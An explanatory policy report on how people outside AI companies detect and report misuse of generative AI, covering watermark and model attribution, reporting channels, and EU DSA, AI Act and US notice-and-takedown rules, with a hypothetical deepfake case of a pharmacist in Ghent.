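# Third-party reporting as a way to detect misuse of deployed AI systems

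## What outsiders can see of AI misuse and how a report travels

Third-party reporting of AI misuse means that people outside an AI company tell the company, a hotline or a regulator that someone is using the company's system to do harm. The person reporting may be the target of a fake nude, a security analyst who has a piece of malware, or a police officer. Companies also look for misuse themselves, and they see far more of what happens on their own systems than anyone else can. Outsiders see the effects of misuse beyond those systems. We don't yet know how much misuse people can catch from these effects, or how many false alarms they would raise.

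Misuse means a person using an AI system to cause harm or to break the law or the rules of the provider, the company that runs the system. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition to sort 191 cases from media reports. It excludes accidents and malfunctions with no discernible actor, such as a chatbot inventing facts, but includes attacks on AI systems themselves. The distinction between misuse and malfunction matters because much of the existing process for taking reports from outsiders is meant for flaw reports, which are structured reports of a defect in an AI system. Someone who discovers a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its safety limits, can report it as a flaw, but a stranger using that jailbreak to run a romance scam is a case of misuse.

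A third-party report is any message saying that misuse has occurred, sent by someone outside the provider other than the suspected misuser. The least formal kind is a flag, sent through a button or menu and usually under the provider's own rules. ChatGPT users can flag a message by tapping the thumbs-down under it and then choosing "Safety or Legal concern". *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, from the Center for American Progress, notes that in early 2024 users of the ChatGPT website could mark an answer only as good or bad. A notice is a formal report that identifies specific content and explains why it is illegal or infringing.

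Internal monitoring is a provider's own detection of misuse, through classifiers, log review or investigators. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI runs automated tools over prompts, outputs and uploads. It may warn the user, block the answer or, in egregious cases, ban the account. Reports from outside supplement this monitoring.

### One report, from discovery to answer

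In a hypothetical case, a customer shows a pharmacist in Ghent an Instagram advertisement in which the pharmacist appears to hold up a slimming pill she has never sold. The advertisement is reported only because the customer recognised her.

The pharmacist knows the picture is false because she was never there, but she does not know that an AI system made it. A stranger would know even less. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) had three researchers with long experience of AI-generated material examine 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers marked 14 as unclear, and they found no clear signs of AI in five posts that turned out to carry the platform's own AI label. The pharmacist could not have relied on labels either, since only 14 of the 43 deepfakes found under search terms such as "war" and "flood" had one. The sample is small, but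 it suggests that most people who see a deepfake have no label to alert them and must spot it themselves.

She could just report the advertisement to Instagram, as many people sensibly would. Instagram can remove the advertisement, but only the company whose system made the picture can close the account that is producing such pictures, so she tries to identify that company. When Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their tests, Instagram's interface let users download videos but not still images, so she takes a screenshot. She puts it through the public checking tool that OpenAI previewed in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The tool finds a watermark, which means OpenAI's software probably processed the picture, though perhaps only to edit a real photograph from her shop's website.

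Next she needs a way to report the advertisement. On its *Report Content* page, OpenAI asks for direct links to the content, an explanation and, if the reporter thinks the content is illegal, the specific law. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. Links suit content on OpenAI's own site, such as a shared chat or a forum post, but hers leads to Instagram, where the advertisement may be gone by the time anyone opens the link.

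With a smaller company, she might have found no reporting channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among the policies that mentioned harmful or insecure output, ten accepted reports of it and twelve ruled them out. These channels are for security flaws, and a vendor without one may still have an abuse address, so the figures are only a rough guide to how ready AI companies are to hear from outsiders. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that even many AI researchers did not know the main developers' channels existed, or which one applied to what. Only three of the 12 let reporters stay anonymous. According to Longpre, in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, people who find a flaw tend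 to keep quiet, email a single company or post about it on social media. There is little reason to expect someone with a grievance and no technical training to do better.

A report can also go to the wrong company and not be passed on. Many apps run on a model that their operator rents from a larger developer. Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards*, a 2024 think-tank report, gives the example of My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Users complained to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require app operators to forward such complaints.

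If the pharmacist's report arrives, it goes into triage, where reports are sorted by urgency and by whether anyone can act on them. OpenAI does this with a mix of automated systems and trained staff. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model, its version, the route by which the user reached it and the location, but most forms collect only the model's name. Anthropic, in *Blocking and removing content from Claude*, asks people reporting safety issues for enough detail to replicate them. These requirements don't quite fit misuse, because the pharmacist has nothing to replicate and can't give the reviewer a way to find the account, which is what the reviewer needs from her.

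If the picture had been a sexual image of a child, having it as evidence could have put her at legal risk, because possessing or sending such an image can be a crime even for someone who means to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the systems warned reporters about this.

OpenAI may then find and suspend the account, fail to find it, or decide that no rule was broken. On its form, OpenAI promises to acknowledge the report and, if it acts, to notify the owner of the content, but it does not promise to tell the reporter the outcome. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services handle illegal content, requires a hosting service to tell people who report such content what it decided, though how far that duty applies to AI providers is a separate legal question.

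### Working out whose system it was

The pharmacist was lucky with her watermark, because the marks that providers add to AI-generated files can be lost when the files are shared. Providers mark images in two main ways. Content Credentials are signed metadata that record which tool made the file and when, in a format from an industry coalition called C2PA. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the picture or sound. The metadata hold more information than a watermark but are easier to lose, since a screenshot doesn't keep them. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 files with ten AI tools, and 15 of the files initially carried machine-readable signals. After the files had passed through social platforms, most of those signals were gone, except the ones that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read.

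Anyone can check for these marks. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* invites users to upload a picture and ask about it. But each company's tool looks for a limited set of marks, so a reporter who doesn't know the source has to try one tool after another, and an empty result does not rule out AI generation. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, tells users to check who issued the metadata before naming a provider, and not to infer an account or a creator from a result. The marks hold no details of the user or the prompt, but if the metadata survive, they may give the model and the time of generation, which could narrow a search through the provider's logs.

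Text is much harder to identify as AI-generated. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, by nudging the random choice between possible next words in a secret pattern. Customers elsewhere who build on its models have to turn the watermark on themselves. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 69.0% of Spanish samples and 42.2% of Romanian ones, though OpenAI has since strengthened the watermark for the weaker languages. The EU's code of practice exempts outputs under about 150 words, which must include many scam messages. OpenAI also limits the text detector to approved bodies such as research institutions, so the victim of a fraudulent email cannot run the check.

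Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, think it is a mistake to rely on watermarks to judge single items. Watermarking needs the provider's cooperation and misses content from models that people host themselves, so they would use it to estimate how much synthetic content a medium holds, much as epidemiologists test wastewater. Such an estimate is of little help to a reporter with only one item to assess. But their doubts apply more to a missing watermark than to a detected one because, as they explain, a detector that looks for a deliberately planted pattern can keep false positives rare.

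Where there is no mark, software can try to recognise a model by its style. *IncreFA* (2026) divides the methods into watermarks, classifiers and inversion, which tries to reconstruct the image with a suspect model and usually needs access to that model's inner workings. Classifiers have become very accurate. The one in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) identified the right source 98.9% of the time on a test with 25 candidates and 95.0% on one with 27. But a classifier identifies only the model, and if that model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, identifying it doesn't lead to a provider who could act. For example, the ransomware PromptLock sends written instructions to a model while it runs, and *AI Meets Ransomware* (Dongaonkar) found that this model is gpt-oss:20b. OpenAI made it, but a criminal can run it on any suitable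 machine without an OpenAI account that could be closed.

Malware that calls a commercial model is easier to trace because it has to include an API key, the string a provider uses to recognise a paying customer's software. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, for the key formats of particular providers. They found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. A key is about the best lead an outsider can report, because its format identifies the provider, which can then look up the account and revoke the key so that the malware can no longer reach the model. However, a key is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Most of the files were harmless software containing leaked keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A criminal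 can also use a stolen key, in which case the account holder is a victim too.

When a user publishes a chat by share link, the page sits on the provider's own site, so there is no doubt about which company's system produced it. Anyone can report the page without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, and Anthropic's *Reporting, Blocking, and Removing Content from Claude* offers a form for the same purpose. But someone has to share the conversation first, and people planning a crime have little reason to do so.

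Providers could instead put the user's identity into every output. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms (2026)* proposes marks of roughly that kind, for investigators to read under controls. Investigators could then trace a reported picture directly to an account, but they could also trace everyone else's pictures, which would be a serious loss of privacy. People who run open-source tools on their own computers could still avoid the marks.

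### What misuse leaves behind

Outsiders' chances depend heavily on the kind of misuse.

| Misuse | What an outsider can come across | What may point to a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised image of a real person | The image, if someone posts or sends it | Watermark; metadata if they survive |
| Scam site or false advertisement | The page, its pictures, the missing money | Marks in the pictures, seldom anything in the text |
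| Bot posts | The posts, which may look odd only in bulk | Very little, unless the operator pastes in a model's refusal by mistake |
| Malware that calls a model | The file, once someone captures it | API key, or the web address the code contacts |
| Private conversation that helps someone plan a crime | Nothing, or a crime with no sign of AI about it | Chat history on a device, if anyone looks |

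Better reporting forms and faster triage can't overcome the limit shown in the bottom row. If a chatbot helps a man work out how to defraud his employer, the employer may discover the fraud and never learn about the chatbot. Only the provider or the company running the app has the conversation. The most visible misuse also isn't necessarily the most harmful. Millions of people can see and report a crude fake of a celebrity, even though a chatbot may be helping someone do something far worse in a conversation no outsider sees.

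This also affects what people think they know about misuse. Marchal and colleagues found that most of their cases took minimal technical skill, but that may equally be true of misuse in general or only of the misuse that gets into the news. They acknowledge that covert operations are probably underreported.

Providers sometimes find public traces of misuse themselves. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's investigators found PromptFlux, experimental malware that uses Gemini to rewrite its code, by scanning VirusTotal uploads for anything that called Gemini, and that Google disabled the assets behind it. A fair count of what third-party reports contribute would exclude cases the provider would have found anyway, but hardly anyone can make that count.

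### Who reports, and what they can see

Victims know things nobody else can know, above all that they never agreed to a picture of them or never said the words attributed to them, but they usually see only their own case. There are far more bystanders, but they know much less and often cannot tell abuse from satire or a paid endorsement. Bystanders who know the misuser are an exception. A sister or flatmate, for example, may see the chat on the screen, and is one of the few outsiders who can see private misuse.

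Security researchers can search thousands of files for keys and prompts and notice when two attacks share a tool, but they can't see what else the accounts behind those attacks are doing. Hotlines, which take reports from the public about child abuse images in particular, see the same image recur across sites. In some countries, the law lets their analysts look at material that would get an ordinary member of the public into legal trouble. Journalists can find many victims of one service and put questions to a company that feels obliged to answer. But they choose stories that readers will care about, so they are slower to cover harms that are dull or develop gradually.

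A rival company may notice the same offender on its own system, or find that someone has used another firm's model to copy its product. The rival knows the technology well but has a commercial interest in the result, and a provider has reason to consider both when assessing its report. Public bodies learn of misuse late but can see more of it than other outsiders. Police who seize a phone can read a conversation that left no public trace, though normally after the crime it helped with.

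### What counts as a good report

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of all misuse that reports bring to the provider's attention. A hotline with careful analysts might have excellent precision and still miss nearly all misuse. Recall is harder to measure because it requires an estimate of all misuse, including misuse in private conversations. Reports can also do harm through over-removal, which is the removal of lawful content or the suspension of an innocent account because of a report.

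Companies tend to publish an action rate, the share of reports after which the provider removed or restricted something. This rate doesn't measure the precision of the reports. A provider that suspended every account anyone complained about would have an action rate of 100%, however bad the complaints, while one that received the pharmacist's accurate report but could not find the account would record no action. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* also points out that OpenAI's DSA figures may count several notices about one incident and do not tie actions to particular notices. Somebody independent has to examine the reports themselves to measure their precision, and somebody has to examine what the provider took down to measure how much over-removal they cause, though by then that material is usually no longer visible.

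Much of what researchers know about such errors comes from notice and takedown, a legal arrangement in which a host keeps its protection from liability by removing content after a valid notice. The best-known version is in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A copyright owner tells a website which file infringes and where it is, and the website avoids liability for the user's upload by removing it promptly. The user can send a counter-notice to get the file back. Because a host risks a lawsuit if it ignores a valid notice but only an annoyed customer if it obeys an invalid one, a cautious host will remove content without checking it closely.

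### Where the evidence comes from

AI does not yet have a record of reports comparable to the one copyright notices have left. Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count? (2026)* acknowledges of its own data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that every one reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that slow harms such as dependency rarely produce an event to report. A rising count is also hard to interpret, because raw counts combine people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

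Providers publish little data on misuse of their systems. In 2024 the Center for American Progress found that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic did not disclose how many violations they detected or heard about from others. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some numbers, such as counts of banned accounts, but these rise and fall with how much a company spends on looking for misuse.

So the stronger evidence comes from outside AI. Researchers have sent test notices to hosting companies to see what they remove, and have audited large collections of real copyright notices. Platforms keep records of flags and their outcomes, as do trusted flaggers (organisations whose notices get priority). Interviewers have asked people why they do or don't report, and theorists have modelled when a report carries information. The evidence on AI itself is mostly individual cases, which can show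 that outsiders sometimes catch misuse but not how often.

Evidence on careless reports, bad-faith reports and over-removal should transfer fairly well to AI misuse, because the people reporting it have the same haste and grudges, and an overworked reviewer at an AI company is probably much like one at a video site. Evidence on recall transfers badly. A host can open the file named in a copyright notice and compare it with the original, and an auditor can search for copies that nobody reported. With AI misuse, the decisive record is often a conversation on the provider's servers, and outside auditors cannot search those servers for conversations that nobody reported.

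## What the law makes providers do with outside reports

The pharmacist in Ghent can write to both Instagram and OpenAI, but EU law gives her much firmer rights against Instagram. EU lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act (DSA) with services like Instagram in mind, which store and publish what their users upload. OpenAI runs a system that generates text and images for its users, and lawyers disagree about how much of that the DSA covers.

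A company's duties under the DSA depend on what it does with other people's content. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. In the text published by the Council of the EU, some duties about reports apply to every hosting service and others only to online platforms.

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
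|---|---|---|
| 16 | Accept notices, confirm receipt, decide, and tell the sender the decision | All hosting services |
| 17 | Give the affected user reasons for a restriction | All hosting services |
| 18 | Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | All hosting services |
| 20 | Hear complaints about decisions for at least six months | Online platforms |
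| 21 | Engage with certified out-of-court dispute bodies | Online platforms |
| 22 | Give priority to trusted flaggers' notices | Online platforms |
| 23 | Suspend people who often post manifestly illegal content or often send manifestly unfounded notices | Online platforms |

Micro and small companies, which the EU defines as having fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, are exempt from the duties in Articles 20 to 23 unless their platform is very large. The exemption can cover AI providers, since a start-up with a handful of employees can run an image generator. If its app hosts any content, the start-up must accept notices about that content, but it doesn't have to offer senders an internal appeal or give priority to notices from trusted flaggers.

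### From notice to decision

Article 16 requires a hosting service to let any person or organisation report specific items that they consider illegal. The reporting form must let the sender include a reasoned explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location (such as a URL), their name and email address, and a statement that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The name and email address aren't required when the report concerns child sexual abuse. This should help people who are afraid to report images of abuse, though keeping a copy as evidence still carries legal risk.

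The article covers only illegal content. Plenty of AI misuse breaks a provider's rules but not the law, and a report about that misuse doesn't count as a notice or carry the rights that come with one.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024) explains that under the EU's version of notice and takedown, a host's protection from liability depends on its not knowing that material is illegal, and that a notice can give it that knowledge. Under Article 16, a notice does so only for the specific item it identifies, and only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

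AI fakes fit this test badly. A reviewer can see what is wrong with a listing for counterfeit passports, but the slimming-pill advertisement just shows a pharmacist holding a box. It is unlawful because she never agreed to it, and the reviewer can't tell that from the picture. Instagram can believe her, ask for proof, or leave the advertisement up and argue later that her notice did not establish anything. The more an offence depends on consent, the less a notice about it binds the host, and consent is at issue in most of the cases that victims report.

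The host must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation in making the decision. Article 16 sets no deadline in hours or days.

If Instagram removes the advertisement or suspends the advertiser, Article 17 requires it to send the advertiser a statement of reasons. The statement covers the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether a notice led to the decision, any use of software in the decision, and how to appeal. Instagram may reveal who sent the notice only where that is strictly necessary, but this does little to protect someone like the pharmacist, since the advertiser can easily guess. A host doesn't have to send a statement if it lacks the user's contact details, or if the content is deceptive commercial material sent in high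 volume, which would cover many scam campaigns.

Under Article 18, a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned. The duty applies regardless of where the information came from, so an outside report, such as a flatmate's email about a violent plan, could trigger it just as an alert from internal monitoring could. Whether an AI company has this duty for its users' conversations depends on whether it hosts them.

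### Appeals and unfounded reports

Article 20 of the DSA lets both sides complain to the platform about a decision. The advertiser can complain if the platform removes the advertisement, and the pharmacist who reported it can complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, so the platform cannot leave them entirely to software. The right to complain is probably the most useful one the DSA gives a reporter after the right to an answer, because a hurried reviewer or an automated system often makes the first refusal, and a complaint forces someone to look again.

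Either side can then go to an out-of-court dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally decides within 90 days, or 180 if the case is very complex, and its decision does not bind the platform. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless the body finds that they manifestly acted in bad faith. The body can charge users no more than a nominal fee. Because a fake nude could keep circulating during those 90 days, the procedure suits users appealing an account suspension better than victims who need content removed quickly.

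Article 23 is the main tool against bad reports. When someone frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their reports for a reasonable period. It has to weigh the number of bad reports, their share of everything that person sent, how serious the abuse was and, where it can tell, what the person intended. Considering the share protects a hotline that sends thousands of notices and gets a few dozen badly wrong.

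The sanction is mild, since it costs the sender no money and a banned sender can presumably return with another email address. It also applies to individuals, so a crowd in which each person sends one false notice may never contain anyone who does so "frequently". Hosts that are not online platforms have no equivalent provision, and Article 16 requires them to process any notice they receive, with no express exception for senders who have already sent many useless ones.

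### Trusted flaggers

Platforms must prioritise notices that trusted flaggers submit within their designated area of expertise, and must decide on them without undue delay. Any organisation can apply for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where it is based. It must show that it has expertise in finding illegal content, is independent from online platforms, and works diligently, accurately and objectively.

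Trusted flaggers get their notices handled faster, but Article 22 does not oblige the platform to agree with them, and the test for when a notice creates knowledge is the same for everyone. In practice, a notice from a child-protection hotline probably persuades a reviewer more than one from a stranger, but that is because of the hotline's reputation.

Trusted flaggers publish yearly reports that sort their notices by host, type of content and the action the host took. The law therefore requires them to publish how often hosts act on their notices, but not how often the notices are correct. If a platform finds that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must tell the coordinator. The platform can't suspend or revoke the flagger's status itself. The coordinator suspends the status during an investigation if it sees legitimate reasons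 for one, and revokes it if the flagger no longer meets the conditions.

Article 22 leaves several practical questions open. It requires flaggers to be independent of platforms but doesn't mention independence from governments, so an authority that can order a platform to remove content might also send it "voluntary" notices that get priority. It sets no deadline for "without undue delay" and no threshold for a "significant number" of bad notices. It also doesn't specify how a platform should check that a message comes from the flagger named on it, which is a serious gap now that anyone can produce a convincing official letter in seconds.

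The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover independence, authentication, speed, suspension, and the separation of flaggers from authorities with removal powers, each of which involves a trade-off. A short deadline helps victims but gives reviewers less time to catch a flagger's mistakes. Quick suspension limits the damage from a careless flagger, but platforms can also use it to sideline a flagger that merely annoys them, because they send the coordinator the evidence. Excluding public authorities would protect lawful speech from informal pressure, but it would also exclude some of the people who know most about terrorism or fraud. The conditions in the regulation remain the legal test, because guidelines can explain Article 22 but cannot amend it.

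### What ChatGPT's designation changed

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the DSA's label for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI's help article *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the figure at 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September 2026.

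ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Two press reports gave earlier dates. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which is a month too early. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December, which is a day or so early, evidently because PPC Land counted four months from the announcement.

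From January, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content, and submit to independent audits. These duties do not give outsiders a new right to report anything. The European Commission noted that ChatGPT already had the general duties of a search engine. Articles 16 to 23 do not mention search engines, so unless a search engine is also a hosting service or an online platform, those duties are limited to things like providing contact points, having clear terms, and publishing yearly reports and user numbers.

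The designation may still help reporters indirectly. Article 35 of the DSA lists measures that a designated service may take against the risks it finds, including faster and better handling of notices and cooperation with trusted flaggers. OpenAI could therefore meet its new duties partly by giving trusted flaggers priority for ChatGPT, and the Commission could ask why if it didn't. This is much weaker than the outright obligation on online platforms.

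Access to data could matter more in the long run. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and judge the company's countermeasures. If these requests covered records of misuse, researchers could begin to estimate how much misuse outside reports miss, which nobody outside the company can do today. It is doubtful that they will, because conversations are very private and Vermeulen and Lemoine regard the legal position of ChatGPT's chat function as unsettled. They think it may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment, even though the Commission designated a search engine.

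The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, relaying reporting by Politico, takes a narrower view of the designation. It would cover asking ChatGPT for the names of the candidates in a local election, but might not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. This was informed guesswork, because the Commission had not yet published the full decision. If this reading is right, the designation does not cover most of the conversations in which people misuse a chatbot.

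### Whether a chatbot's answer is hosted content

The stronger reporting rights apply only to hosting, which the law defines as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. A chatbot's answer doesn't seem to meet this definition, because the model produced it rather than the user.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept this about answers but argue that ChatGPT hosts prompts. Users type the prompts themselves, and ChatGPT keeps them so that people can return to old conversations, continue them and share them. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that users implicitly ask for this storage. Their case is easier to make for custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that paying users build by adding instructions and files, because someone who builds one clearly wants OpenAI to store it until further notice.

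To qualify as an online platform, a service must also make the hosted information available to a potentially unlimited public. Ordinary prompts don't meet this requirement because they stay private. Anyone with the link can open a shared conversation, but Lorente and Gardhouse think shared conversations still fall short as long as ChatGPT has no public directory of them. Public custom GPTs do qualify in their view, because any registered user can search for one and use it. They also argue that search engines in general are hosting services, since they store queries to personalise results, so they classify ChatGPT as a hybrid, a search engine with an online platform inside it.

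| Part of ChatGPT | Status on Lorente and Gardhouse's view | What an outside reporter gets |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | Not hosted content | No clear right under Article 16 |
| A private prompt | Hosted | A right to send a notice, if the reporter can identify the prompt |
| A conversation shared by link | Hosted, not yet a platform | Notice and a decision |
| A public custom GPT | Online platform | Notice, appeal, and priority for trusted flaggers |

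The account of custom GPTs is convincing, but the account of prompts is less so. People who ask a chatbot a question want an answer, and storage is mostly a by-product. A user who opens a temporary chat, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days, has asked for nearly the opposite of storage, and a careful misuser would presumably choose a temporary chat. The claim that all search engines are hosts is even weaker. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that legal scholars have reached no consensus on it, and that the Council once proposed giving search engines the liability rules for caching, meaning temporary storage to speed up transmission. If a search engine hosts only its users' queries, being a host does little to help someone who wants to report a web page it returned.

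Even if their view were fully accepted, it would not help the pharmacist much. If OpenAI does host the prompt that produced her picture, then under Article 16 her notice should give the exact location of that content, and she could not know the address of a stranger's private chat. The article also allows for "additional information" suited to the type of service, and the picture's metadata might be enough if it survived. Otherwise, she could not complete the notice she has a right to send.

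Her lawyer might instead argue from the wording of Articles 16 and 17. Article 16 refers to illegal items on the host's service and does not require that a user provided them, whereas Article 17 is expressly about information from users. If OpenAI is a host for some purposes, perhaps people can also send it notices about answers stored in the chat history. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a company could reply that a host's duties extend only to what it hosts.

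The DSA's liability exemptions would probably not cover an answer that OpenAI's model wrote, whatever the Commission called the service. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, a law firm's annotated copy of the DSA's liability rules, includes the recital under which the exemptions do not cover information that comes from somewhere other than the user. The platform label alone could therefore hardly have shielded OpenAI from liability, although *The Next Web* also argues that it would have, on the grounds that platform law protects companies that host other people's material.

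If OpenAI has no liability protection for ChatGPT's answers, it cannot lose that protection by ignoring a notice, so it lacks a host's usual incentive to act on one. It may have other reasons to act, since it could be liable for its own output under national law and ignoring a report would look bad in court. But there is not yet any record of how well those incentives work.

Many people wanted the search-engine label, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) made the case for it six months before the designation. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which could include a written answer instead of a list of links. The piece also argues that the Commission put substance over form when it fined X in December 2025, and should do the same here. Lorente and Gardhouse add that a recital of the EU's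 AI Act mentions chatbots that search the web, and cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries.

Against this, Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* notes that lawmakers wrote these categories in 2022, before generative AI had much of a role in how people find information, and questions whether writing an answer is the same activity as searching. The Commission's reading seems sound for answers that rest on a web search. It is a stretch for answers drawn only from what the model learned in training, where Lorente and Gardhouse have to argue that a model's internal representations work much like an index. In any case, the label does little to improve the handling of individual reports. The advocates wanted it for its duties on systemic risk and media pluralism instead.

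OpenAI does more than the narrowest reading of the law would require. It runs an Article 16 form, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, search, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. According to the letter, the company's figures include notices from trusted flaggers, and users can challenge certain decisions under Article 20. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said it may respond to a report by blocking a search result, disabling a shared link, restricting a GPT or closing an account. It checks content against its own rules first, and considers the law only if the content passes and someone has alleged that it is illegal.

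So a reporter may well get a proper answer from OpenAI regardless of who is right about hosting. The legal dispute matters when OpenAI declines to answer, or when a smaller competitor without such a form decides it has no obligations to outsiders.

### Why Grok inside X is different

The same kind of answer can fall under much stricter rules when the chatbot is built into a social network. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source saying that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different "if it had been integrated into a social media, as Grok is".

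Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X. If it posts a sexualised picture of a woman in a reply, the picture is on an online platform and has a web address she can include in a notice. X must tell her its decision and consider her complaint if it rejects the notice. If a trusted flagger reports the picture for her, X must give that report priority. The Commission can also take action against X over how it runs this system as a whole. According to PPC Land, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026.

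If the same woman's ex-boyfriend makes the same picture in a private chat and sends it to his friends, the harm to her could be just as bad, but she has no link to report, and the company whose system generated the picture may not count as its host. The DSA gives people who report the most help once AI output has been posted publicly, when they can get copies removed, and much less help with the account that keeps producing them.

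### American notice rules

Section 512, the notice-and-takedown rule of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, requires more of the sender than the DSA does. The sender must identify the copyrighted work, point to the infringing copy, sign the notice, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also state that the information is accurate and swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner. The oath does not cover the claim of infringement.

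Section 512 has a separate safe harbour for search engines and other services that link to infringing pages and remove the links on notice, so American courts don't have to decide whether a search engine is a host. Generated answers raise the same difficulty as under the DSA, though, because the hosting safe harbour covers material stored "at the direction of a user".

The host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving a valid counter-notice, unless the copyright owner goes to court. Under Section 512(f), anyone who knowingly and materially misrepresents that material is infringing is liable for the resulting damage, including legal fees. The same applies to a false counter-notice. The DSA gives victims of false notices no comparable claim. Section 512(f) claims are hard to win, however, because the misrepresentation must be knowing. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a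 federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they send a notice, but need only a sincere belief that it isn't. A careless sender who sincerely believes a mistaken claim is therefore not liable, though carelessness may well produce more wrong notices than lying does.

The pharmacist does not own the copyright in a fake picture of herself, so Section 512 would not help her unless the forger started from a photograph she took.

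The Take It Down Act of 2025 addresses a kind of AI misuse that victims are best placed to spot. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal requirements.

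Under Article 16, a victim may have to wait while the host considers whether her case is clear enough. The 48-hour limit solves that problem, but it also encourages removal, because a platform is protected from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith and risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful one. The Act provides no counter-notice for the person whose post is removed and no equivalent of section 512(f) for false requests. Most people would accept that trade-off for fake nudes of private individuals, but it looks worse if someone uses a request to remove a news photograph or a lawful picture of somebody else.

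The duty applies mainly to websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for users' content, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It probably doesn't cover an image generator with no public gallery.

### Telling a regulator

A reporter can also go to a regulator instead of the company. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with the law. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle complainants to a decision on their case. Companies that build products on another firm's general-purpose model have a separate right to complain to the Commission's AI Office.

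Article 85 complaints are about breaches of the Act, which mostly concern how companies design, document and deploy their systems. Someone could use one to report a developer that skipped a required safeguard. But if a fraudster misused a system whose developer complied with the Act, there may be no infringement to complain about, and the authority has no obvious way to get the fraudster's account closed. Enough complaints about the same system might still show a regulator that its safeguards don't work.

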